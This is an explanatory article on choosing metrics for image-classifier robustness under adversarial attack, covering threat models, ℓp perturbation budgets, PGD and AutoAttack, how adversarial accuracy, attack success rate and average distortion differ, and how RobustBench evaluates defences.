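# Choosing metrics for classifier robustness under adversarial attack

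## Classifiers, attacks and the size of a perturbation

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a photograph to "cat" or "truck", or a file to "malware" or "harmless". Most research uses neural networks that classify images. Most of the test cases come from three public collections of labelled images: MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes).

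A network receives an image as a list of numbers, x. An MNIST digit has 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Researchers usually scale these values to between 0 and 1. The network computes a score for every class from x, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images whose predicted label matches the true label, y.

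An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it, without changing its true label. If an attacker paints over a handwritten 3 until it is an 8, a network that answers "8" has made no mistake, so the altered image is not an adversarial example. Researchers worry about much smaller alterations. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) noted in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that changes too slight for a person to see could fool the best image networks of the time with high probability.

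### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, the stated assumptions about the attacker. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) divides these assumptions into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for an image of a stop sign. Targeted attacks are harder, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not the reverse.

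Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the classifier. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the network's design, its internal parameters and any defence. In black-box settings, the attacker may only be able to send queries and read the scores, or may see only the predicted label. An attacker who can't query the target can still try a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute network on similar data and building adversarial examples against it in the hope that they also fool the target.

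Transfer attacks often fail. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested a strong one called LGV on ImageNet, and its success rate dropped from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target network had a defence from 2020. Such a low rate reflects the attacker's limited knowledge of the target as well as the classifier's strength. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for comparing defences, therefore assumes an attacker who knows the model fully.

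The attacker's capabilities, meaning the changes the threat model permits, need a more careful definition. Nearly all research limits the attacker to small changes, and defining "small" requires a way to measure size.

### Four distances and a budget

Take an image of just three grey pixels with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.6). One attacker turns it into (0.2, 0.8, 0.2), which leaves the first pixel alone, brightens the second by 0.3 and darkens the third by 0.4. Another attacker brightens all three pixels by 0.25. The four common distances, written ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and known together as ℓp distances, give these sizes:

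| Distance | How to compute it | Change of (0, +0.3, −0.4) | Change of (+0.25, +0.25, +0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Count the pixels that changed | 2 | 3 |
| ℓ1 | Add up the changes, ignoring their signs | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ℓ2 | Square the changes, add them, take the square root | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| ℓ∞ | Take the largest single change | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Brightening everything is the larger change under ℓ0 and ℓ1 but the smaller one under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that attacks generally produce denser perturbations as the norm goes from ℓ0 to ℓ∞. An ℓ0 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels to any colour, whereas an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. For colour images, ℓ0 also needs a convention for what counts as one change. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, for example, count a pixel once, however many of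 its three colour values change.

None of these distances matches how different two images look to people. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the right is barely noticeable but can be a large change under all four. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner acknowledged in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that no distance captures human perception perfectly, and they used ℓp distances partly because earlier work had used them. Croce and colleagues treat robustness to small ℓp changes as necessary but not sufficient.

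Once the distance is chosen, the threat model sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Under ℓ∞, RobustBench uses ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The denominator is 255 because computers store each colour value in an image as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. The budget is meant to be small enough that no permitted change alters the true label.

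The leaderboard's ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. This budget and the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 each allow changes that the other forbids, so neither is simply stricter. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 makes a change with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ2 budget allows a single colour value to shift by 0.5, which is sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

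### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

An attack, in this literature, is an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples. Cinà and colleagues sort the attacks that rely on gradients into two families, which pull in opposite directions. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the change within that limit that does the most damage:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its size under the chosen distance, and L is the loss, a number that rises as the network moves away from the correct answer. A minimum-norm attack has no budget. It insists on an error and looks for the smallest change that produces one:

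minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the predicted label of x + δ differing from y

In both cases x + δ must remain a valid image, with all values between 0 and 1. A fixed-budget attack tends to return images that the network misclassifies with high confidence, with perturbations that use much of the budget, while a minimum-norm attack tends to return images that the network only just misclassifies.

The best-known fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues made the standard test. Under ℓ∞ it works as follows:

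1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, its sign shows whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original, and any that has left the range from 0 to 1. This is the "projection".
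5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. If the network still answers correctly, start again from another random point.

Each round computes x_new = Π(x_old + α · sign(∇L(x_old, y))), where ∇L is the gradient and Π is the projection. Suppose a value is originally 0.500 and the budget is 8/255, so it must stay between 0.469 and 0.531. With a step size α of 2/255, four steps in the same direction bring it to the edge, and the projection cancels a fifth step in that direction.

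Minimum-norm attacks use the same gradients differently. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for failing to fool the network. DDN, the attack that *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) builds on, searches for a misclassification within a given limit, as a fixed-budget attack does, and then shrinks the limit step by step. Fixed-budget attacks can also be used to find minimum perturbations. Dong and colleagues did this by running them at many values of ε and homing in on the smallest that still worked. Conversely, a single minimum-norm run on each image gives a success count for every budget, found by counting the perturbations that fit within it.

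To test how well PGD searches for the worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But they could not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss, and they accepted that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst case. PGD can also miss adversarial examples when a network's gradients are flat or misleading, a property called gradient masking.

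### The minimum perturbation, and why attacks only bound it

The minimum perturbation, r(x), is the size of the smallest change to a test image x that makes the classifier err. It is zero if the classifier already gets the unaltered image wrong. Ideally, we would know r(x) for every test image, because the true adversarial accuracy at any budget ε is the share of images with r(x) greater than ε.

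Computing r(x) exactly is usually impractical. Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If permitted changes to the image can switch several units between these two states, an exact method may have to check every combination of states. The problem is NP-hard, and exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Under ℓ0 the problem is harder still because the attacker also chooses which pixels to alter. Deng and colleagues count about 2.4 trillion ways to pick five pixels from an MNIST-sized image.

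On small networks, it is possible to compute the smallest adversarial perturbation exactly and compare it with what attacks find. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) took a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units and used a program that can prove whether any adversarial example lies within a given distance of an input. They repeatedly narrowed that distance to approach the true minimum. They attempted 90 searches for each combination of network and distance metric. Under ℓ∞ on the ordinarily trained network, only 38 finished, and in those the true minimum was on average about 12% smaller than the perturbation found by the Carlini–Wagner attack. In many cases it was 30% or 40% smaller. The attack had followed the gradient to a point where no small step helped, while a closer adversarial example lay in another direction.

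An attack gives an upper bound on r(x), because r(x) can be no larger than any adversarial perturbation the attack finds. An image on which the attack fails may still have an adversarial example that the attack missed. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on true adversarial accuracy, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change within the budget can alter the label. To save time, most verifiers check a simplified set of outputs that contains everything the network could produce, and possibly more. If this set contains no error, the image is safe. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce that error. The share of images with a proof, called certified accuracy, is therefore a lower bound on true adversarial accuracy.

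The upper bound guarantees only that some perturbation of that size causes an error, and most random changes of the same size may well be harmless. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) overstates the guarantee when it says that every perturbation larger than the upper bound causes an error.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) determined, for several networks, whether each image in the MNIST test set had an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. For one network with a large ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, accuracy under PGD was 60.8%, and the best earlier proof method guaranteed 37.5%. The true figure was 51.0%, so PGD overstated robustness by almost ten percentage points. For a network of the same design with a budget of 0.1, the overstatement was only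 about 0.3 points. PGD was most likely to miss adversarial examples on images whose minimum perturbation was close to the budget.

Most networks in use are too large for their robust accuracy to be computed exactly, so it can only be given as an interval. In an MNIST example from *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026), attacks showed that robust accuracy was at most 48%. One verifier alone certified 22% of the images, and first running another that needs less computation raised this to 36% on the same network. Proof methods are still improving quickly on small problems. When five pixels could be changed, Deng and colleagues settled 87.2% of their test cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier tool. RobustBench, which ranks much larger models, reports only the upper bound from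 attacks, on the grounds that it is usually much closer to the true value than the certified lower bound.

Even if we knew r(x) exactly for every image, we would still have to choose how to summarise it. Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same four images. The first has a minimum ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.035 on every image, while the second has 0.01, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.10. At the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the first gets all four images right under attack and the second gets two. At a budget of 0.05, the first gets none right and the second still gets two. On average, the second needs the larger perturbation, 0.055 against 0.035. Researchers summarise such results as adversarial accuracy, misclassification rate, attack success rate or average distortion, and in practice they compute all four from the perturbations a particular attack finds rather than from r(x) itself. Measuring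 robustness therefore requires choosing both a metric and an attack.

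## Four common metrics and what each one counts

An attack divides the test inputs into three groups: those the classifier already got wrong, those it gets wrong only under attack, and those it gets right throughout. N is the number of test inputs, C is the number the classifier gets right without an attack, and S is the number of those C inputs that the attack turns into errors. Clean accuracy is C/N. Three of the four common metrics need only these counts, while average distortion also needs the size of each perturbation, ‖δ‖.

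| Metric | Formula | Denominator | A more robust classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy | (C − S) / N | All test inputs | Higher |
| Misclassification rate | (N − C + S) / N | All test inputs | Lower |
| Attack success rate | S / C | Inputs initially classified correctly | Lower |
| Average distortion | Sum of ‖δ‖ over a set T, divided by the size of T | The inputs in T, which the researcher chooses | Higher |

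Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and an attack turns 450 of those 900 into errors. Adversarial accuracy is 45%, the misclassification rate is 55% and the attack success rate is 50%.

Adversarial accuracy counts an input as an error if the classifier gets it wrong before the attack, since an attacker who wants an error can leave that input unchanged. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, attack only the images that the classifier initially gets right, then divide the number still classified correctly by the total number of test images.

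The misclassification rate is 100% minus adversarial accuracy, provided that both cover the same inputs. If a researcher attacks only the 900 images that the classifier originally got right, the share it then gets wrong is 50% instead of 55%, and this is the attack success rate even if the researcher reports it as the misclassification rate.

The attack success rate leaves out initial errors because the attack did not cause them. *SoundBreak* (2026), which tests attacks on models that answer questions using sound, images and text, gives this reason for its definition. If a classifier gets 40% of its inputs right and an attack changes nothing, the misclassification rate is 60% but the attack success rate is zero.

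Average distortion is the most loosely defined of the four metrics. The researcher has to choose a distance and decide whether T contains every input, only those classified correctly before the attack, or only those on which the attack succeeded. The choice of T alone can change which of two classifiers looks more robust, as the worked example below shows.

### The identity linking the rates

For an input to count towards adversarial accuracy, the classifier must get it right without an attack and the attack must then fail on it. Multiplying and dividing by C separates the two requirements:

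(C − S)/N = (C/N) × (C − S)/C = (C/N) × (1 − S/C)

adversarial accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

In the example of 1,000 images, this is 90% × 50% = 45%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state the identity in this form. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) rearranges it to compute the attack success rate as 1 minus the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy. The paper compares methods of adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples to classify them correctly. One of its CIFAR-10 networks had a clean accuracy of 78.87% and an adversarial accuracy of 62.37% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The ratio is 79.08%, so the attack success rate was 20.92%.

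A common shortcut is to skip the multiplication and treat "1 − attack success rate" as the adversarial accuracy. For this network the shortcut would give 79.08%, which is higher than its accuracy on unaltered images. No network can keep more images right under attack than it had right beforehand. The shortcut overstates adversarial accuracy by

(1 − clean accuracy) × (1 − attack success rate),

which here comes to 16.7 percentage points. The overstatement disappears when clean accuracy is 100%. It also disappears in the trivial case where the attack succeeds on every input and both figures are zero.

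Djilani and colleagues state the shortcut correctly, for a model with 100% test accuracy. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), a study of defences for text classifiers, defines adversarial accuracy as 100 minus the attack success rate without that condition. It describes the success rate as the percentage of instances for which the attack constructs an adversarial example. If "instances" covers all the test texts and the attack gets credit for texts that were already wrong, the subtraction is correct. If it covers only the texts that the classifier initially got right, the result is too high. Readers have to find out which denominator the researchers used before comparing such a figure with another paper's.

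The identity also assumes that an attack never corrects a mistake. Attacks that follow a classifier's gradients away from the true label are unlikely to do so, but cruder alterations can turn a wrong answer into the right one by chance. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much this matters. They tested 36 image classifiers on alterations such as geometric patterns laid over the picture. They had no originals for some of the altered image sets and could not tell which images each classifier would have got right before the alteration, so they estimated the attack success rate from accuracy on a similar set of clean images and accuracy on the altered images.

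To check the estimate, they turned to 19 attacks for which they had both versions of every image. Across the 684 combinations of classifier and attack, the estimate was too low by an average of 3.09 percentage points. Some images that a classifier had initially got wrong became right after the alteration, which made the fall in accuracy look smaller than the damage. Write f for the share of initial errors that the attack corrects. Accuracy on the altered images is then

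clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) + (1 − clean accuracy) × f.

If clean accuracy is 80% and the attack causes the classifier to correctly label 12% of the inputs it originally got wrong, estimating the attack success rate from clean and robust accuracy gives a figure 3 percentage points too low. Zimmerli and colleagues found that the estimate still ranked the classifiers consistently, so the error affected the individual figures more than the comparison.

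The identity also fails for targeted attacks, but for a different reason, which is that errors that miss the target label do not count as successes. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 inputs right, and a targeted attack moves 30 of them to the target label and another 10 to some other wrong label. The targeted success rate is 30/80, or 37.5%, so the identity gives an adversarial accuracy of 50%. The true figure is 40%, because the classifier now gets only 40 inputs right.

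### Names that cover different quantities

Papers use these names inconsistently, and sometimes several names stand for the same quantity. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on systems that recognise targets in radar images, uses "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" as names for S/C. Its main metric averages this rate over the classes, so a class with few images counts as much as a class with many.

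Using one name for different quantities is more likely to mislead, and papers define "attack success rate" in at least three ways. In the earlier example, the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly before the attack and 450 correctly after it. The definition in *SoundBreak* gives a success rate of 50%. *RDI* (2025) divides all errors on attacked inputs by the number of attacked inputs, which gives 55%. This is the misclassification rate, so the paper correctly defines adversarial accuracy as 1 minus this figure. Djilani and colleagues count the inputs whose predicted label changes under attack, whether or not it was correct before. Their formula gives 45% if the attack doesn't change the predicted labels of the 100 images that were already misclassified.

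Djilani and colleagues compute the prediction change rate. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) also compute it in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, but in their testing tool, AURORA, they call it the "misclassification rate" and use "attack success rate" only for targeted attacks. DEEPSEC, an earlier testing platform, measures misclassification against the true label. On the 1,000 images, the misclassification rate would therefore be 55% by DEEPSEC's definition and 45% by AURORA's.

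AURORA also reports "attack deterioration", the relative fall from clean accuracy to adversarial accuracy. A fall from 90% to 45% is a relative fall of 50%, which is the attack success rate as *SoundBreak* defines it. The two metrics can differ in AURORA, however, because the tool attacks every input, including those the classifier already gets wrong, and so may correct some errors.

Even "adversarial accuracy" can be ambiguous. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the percentage of adversarial examples that the classifier gets wrong for white-box attacks, but as the percentage it gets right for black-box attacks. The paper's white-box results make sense only as percentages of correct answers. An undefended CIFAR-10 network scores 0.0% under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ limit, and the best defended network scores 55.5%.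 If these were error rates, the attack would never have fooled the undefended network but would have fooled the best defended one more than half the time.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, distinguish adversarial accuracy from the attack failure rate. The attack failure rate counts inputs for which the attack finds no adversarial example, while adversarial accuracy counts only those that the classifier also gets right when unaltered. If an attack skips inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, it produces no adversarial examples for them, so the failure rate can count those inputs in the classifier's favour. Mu and Lim say that researchers have never agreed on which metric represents robustness.

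Many of these differences come from the choice of what to compare the new prediction with. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three options used in the literature: the classifier's earlier prediction, the true label of the original input, and the true label of the altered input. The table applies each comparison to an image of a handwritten 3.

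| What happens | Earlier prediction | Original true label | True label after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network reads the 3 correctly, and a slight change makes it answer 5 | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| The network already reads the 3 as a 5, and the attack leaves it alone | Attack fails | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| The network reads the 3 as a 5, and a slight change makes it answer 3 | Attack succeeds | Attack fails | Attack fails |
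| The network reads the 3 correctly, the attacker paints it into an 8, and the network answers 8 | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the last column because only that comparison guarantees that the classifier has mislabelled the altered input. They tried the definitions on a simple problem in which the inputs were random strings of 0s and 1s and the correct answer was "yes" if certain positions all held a 1. The definitions sometimes gave significantly different results.

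Nobody can compute the true label of every altered photograph, but a small enough budget rules out the case of the painted 8 and makes the last two columns equivalent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that all three definitions nearly coincide in practice, because changes are small and classifiers are highly accurate. The point about accuracy is weaker for adversarially trained networks. The CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 78.87% misclassifies about a fifth of its images before any attack, and for those images, comparing the new prediction with the earlier one can give a different answer from comparing it with the true label.

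The prediction change rate has the practical advantage of needing no true labels. The operator of a network intrusion detector can compute it on last night's traffic before anyone has worked out which connections were hostile. Silva and colleagues recommend it for such cases, but add that it does not show whether the new prediction is correct.

### Two models with the same adversarial accuracy

A small constructed example shows how the metrics can disagree. Two models are tested on the same ten inputs under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the perturbations below are in units of 1/255. So that weaknesses in the attack don't affect the comparison, we assume that it finds the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification for each input and does not change inputs that the model already gets wrong.

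Model A classifies nine inputs correctly, with minimum perturbations of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Model B classifies seven correctly, with minimum perturbations of 3, 6, 7, 9, 9, 10 and 10. The attack succeeds on five of A's inputs and three of B's, leaving each model with four correct answers.

| Metric at a budget of 8 | Model A | Model B | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% | A |
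| Adversarial accuracy | 40% | 40% | Neither |
| Misclassification rate | 60% | 60% | Neither |
| Attack success rate | 56% | 43% | B |
| Prediction change rate | 50% | 30% | B |
| Average distortion over initially correct inputs | 6.9 | 7.7 | B |
| Average distortion with initial errors counted as zero | 6.2 | 5.4 | A |
| Average distortion over successes within the budget | 4.0 | 5.3 | B |

Adversarial accuracy and the misclassification rate depend only on the model's final predictions. Both count an error the model makes without an attack the same as one the attacker causes. Neither measures how narrowly an input survives or fails, so an input that fails at a perturbation size of 2 counts the same as one that fails at 7.

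The attack success rate measures the share of its initially correct answers that a model loses under attack. A starts with nine correct answers and loses five, while B starts with seven and loses three. By the identity, both have an adversarial accuracy of 4/10 (9/10 × 4/9 for A and 7/10 × 4/7 for B). Anyone who used "1 − attack success rate" as the adversarial accuracy would get 44% for A and 57% for B, and would wrongly report a 13-point lead for B.

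B's advantage is even larger on the prediction change rate. When the attack skips inputs that the model already misclassifies, this rate equals S/N, which is clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy. It is 50% for A, whose accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, and 30% for B, whose accuracy falls from 70% to 40%. A model that got every input wrong would have a rate of zero, the best possible score. Mu and Lim's attack failure rate has the same weakness if it counts skipped inputs as failed attacks, and would then be 50% for A and 70% for B.

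Making A worse can improve most of its scores. Suppose A misclassifies its two most fragile inputs, those with minimum perturbations of 2 and 3, even before the attack, and nothing else changes. Clean accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, and adversarial accuracy stays at 40%. The attack success rate improves from 56% to 43%, because the attack now breaks three inputs out of seven. The prediction change rate improves from 50% to 30%. Average distortion rises from 6.9 to 8.1 over initially correct inputs, and from 4.0 to 5.0 over successes within the budget. The only average that gets worse is the one that counts initial errors as zero, which falls from 6.2 to 5.7. No input is safer than before, but A now looks more robust than B on the average over initially correct inputs, where it previously looked less robust.

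Djilani and colleagues chose a success rate because they wanted to compare networks with different clean accuracies, and adversarial accuracy depends on clean accuracy as well as on resistance to attack. But their formula, the prediction change rate over all inputs, does not remove the influence of clean accuracy. Dividing by C, the number of correct answers on clean inputs, is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a training method makes correct answers harder to overturn. This removes the influence only partly, because a model can still improve its score by misclassifying fragile inputs before they are attacked.

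The same disagreement occurs between real networks. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* reports results for two ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples from different attacks. The network trained with the MIFGSM attack has a clean accuracy of 78.86% and an adversarial accuracy of 61.78%, while the one trained with VNIFGSM has 62.17% and 49.17%. The MIFGSM network classifies almost 13 more images per hundred correctly under attack, yet its attack success rate is slightly worse, at 21.66% against 20.91%, so the two networks look nearly equal on success rate alone.

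Reporting clean accuracy beside either rate solves much of this problem, because readers can then use the identity to calculate the other rate. The choice between the two rates still matters when ranking classifiers by a single number.

### What goes into an average distortion

The averages for A and B depend on how we treat inputs for which no successful perturbation was found, and inputs that need none because they are already misclassified. Over the initially correct inputs, the minimum perturbations add up to 62 for A and 54 for B. Dividing by the number of initially correct inputs, nine for A and seven for B, gives 6.9 and 7.7, so B looks more robust. Dividing by all ten inputs gives 6.2 and 5.4, so A looks more robust. The order changes only because the first calculation leaves B's three initial errors out of the denominator and the second includes them.

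Counting an initial error as zero fits the definition of the minimum perturbation. Diochnos and colleagues likewise define robustness as the average distance from an input to the nearest misclassified input, and this distance is zero for an input that is already misclassified. Under this convention, a model cannot raise its average by misclassifying fragile inputs, but the average mixes clean accuracy with resistance to attack, as adversarial accuracy does.

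Averaging only over the successes within the budget is harder to defend as a measure of robustness, because the average can fall when a model becomes more robust. Suppose a new defence raises the minimum perturbation of one of A's inputs from 6 to 9. That input now survives, and adversarial accuracy rises from 40% to 50%. The average now covers only the remaining successes, which have perturbations of 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it falls from 4.0 to 3.5.

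The average over successes may reveal almost nothing about the classifier when the attack has a fixed budget. If the attack pushed every successful perturbation to the limit, both A and B would have an average of 8. Guo and colleagues report an average of 1.9% for each of their five CIFAR-10 networks under a PGD attack with an ℓ2 limit, although accuracy under that attack ranged from 0.9% to 63.5%. They use average distortion mainly to measure how noticeable the altered images are, so a low value indicates a stealthy attack. When researchers use minimum perturbations to measure robustness, they instead take a low value as a sign of a weak classifier.

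The units also vary. Guo and colleagues divide the norm of each perturbation by the norm of the original image, so the same change produces a larger value on a dark image than on a bright one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the mean squared error, which is the square of the ℓ2 distance divided by the number of values in the image. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 photograph equals a mean squared error of about 0.00008.

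Squaring the perturbation sizes can also change which classifier ranks higher, because it gives large perturbations extra weight. If fooling one classifier takes ℓ2 perturbations of 1 and 5 on two images, and fooling another takes 3.5 on both, the second has the higher plain average (3.5 versus 3), but the first has the higher average of squares (13 versus 12.25).

A researcher can avoid leaving failed attacks out of a distance comparison by using an attack that always succeeds. Burkard and Lagesse (2019) did this in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, which compared variants of a small network for reading MNIST digits. They chose the Carlini–Wagner attack partly because it found an adversarial example for every input they tried, so every input contributed a distance. Their standard network was at least 98% accurate on unaltered digits,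 so it misclassified few of them before any attack.

Repeating targeted attacks on many images for every variant took too much computation, so the researchers picked one typical image of each digit and measured how far it had to move to reach each of the other nine classes. The resulting average covers ten chosen images and 90 label changes. It gives equal weight to turning a 3 into an 8 and turning a 3 into a 4, even though an attacker who would accept any error would choose the easier change.

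## The case for accuracy under a strong attack of fixed size

Most researchers report robustness as adversarial accuracy at one fixed budget, and the main argument for this is that readers can compare the results. When Croce and colleagues set up their leaderboard, there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, but it was often unclear which defences made a classifier more robust and which only made the usual attacks fail. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), who criticise the fixed-budget approach, share this complaint in *ROBIC*, where they repeat the cliché that no two papers report the same statistics for the same attack, model and images.

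The proposed remedy is for everyone to test their classifiers with the same images, distance measure, budget and attack, and to report accuracy as a single percentage. Anyone with a copy of a classifier can then rerun the test and check the figure.

Earlier attempts at a common test had gaps, according to Croce and colleagues. DEEPSEC averaged its results over several attacks. If one attack in ten breaks an image, the classifier still gets 90% credit for that image, although a real attacker would use the attack that works. RobustML had no standard attack and relied on outsiders to submit evaluations, which they seldom did. Competitions in 2017 and 2018 recorded only the best defences at the time.

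Instead of using a standard attack, an expert can design an adaptive attack for one particular defence. Adaptive attacks have broken many defences that had passed ordinary tests, but RobustBench describes them as "very time-consuming" and by definition impossible to standardise. It argues that a standard attack gives accurate results for most classifiers if the benchmark excludes a few troublesome kinds, and it treats adaptive attacks as a supplement.

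### How AutoAttack works

The standard attack is AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They traced many failures of PGD to two causes: its fixed step size, and its usual loss function, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that have survived so far:

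1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.** This version of PGD sets its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget, so that it can cross the whole permitted region, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, the first checks come after 22, 41 and 57 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check have raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.
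2. **Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed at chosen labels.** The attack tries to turn the image into each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Its loss, the difference of logits ratio or DLR, compares gaps between the network's scores ("logits" are the raw scores before conversion to probabilities).
3. **FAB.** This minimum-norm attack looks for the closest point at which the network changes its answer. It also tries nine wrong classes, and it succeeds if the perturbation it finds fits within the budget.
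4. **Square Attack.** This attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if the network labels it correctly before any attack and all four attacks fail. An attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, even if it was aiming for a particular class.

The combination can be stronger than its strongest attack, because attacks with similar success rates may break different images. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with bilateral adversarial training, the four attacks reduced accuracy to 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% when run separately, and to 29.35% when combined.

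Users have nothing to tune in AutoAttack, since Croce and Hein kept the settings the same for every dataset, network and distance. A researcher therefore can't weaken the test by picking a poor step size, whether by accident or to make a defence look better. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the "minimal test for any new defense" and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

### How far published figures fell

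Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, most of them from papers at leading conferences. Adversarial accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one. For 13 networks it fell by more than 10 percentage points, and for eight of those by more than 30. The one exception differed from its published figure by only 0.03 points, and its developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that took far more computation. The accuracy of one MNIST network fell from a published 64.25% to zero. AutoAttack also lowered all nine results for defences with random components, seven of them by more than 10 points.

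These corrections changed the defences' ranking as well as their scores. The table shows five CIFAR-10 networks tested at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Published adversarial accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.35% |
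| PGD adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% |

The method of Mądry and colleagues comes last on the published figures, more than 20 points behind the leader. Under AutoAttack it comes second, ahead of three methods that had supposedly surpassed it. All five papers reported the same metric, so the reversal came entirely from differences in the strength of their attacks. This is the best evidence for using a common attack, because agreeing on the metric alone did not prevent the error.

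### RobustBench's rules and its scores in 2026

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to submitted networks at the fixed budgets given earlier. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier for which they know of no reliable standard attack:

- **Classifiers whose gradients are generally zero**, for instance because they round their inputs to a few coarse levels. A gradient-based attack has no direction to follow.
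- **Classifiers with random components**, which can answer the same image differently on different runs. Even the definition of adversarial accuracy has to change for them.
- **Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem each time they label an image.** Computing gradients through such a procedure is very difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues admit that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer reliable scores for fewer defences to doubtful scores for all of them. Each entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, so that they can run the test themselves. They mark results as unverified if they have not received the network, and they note the use of extra training data, which gives a clear advantage. A separate column lists the "best known" adversarial accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation.

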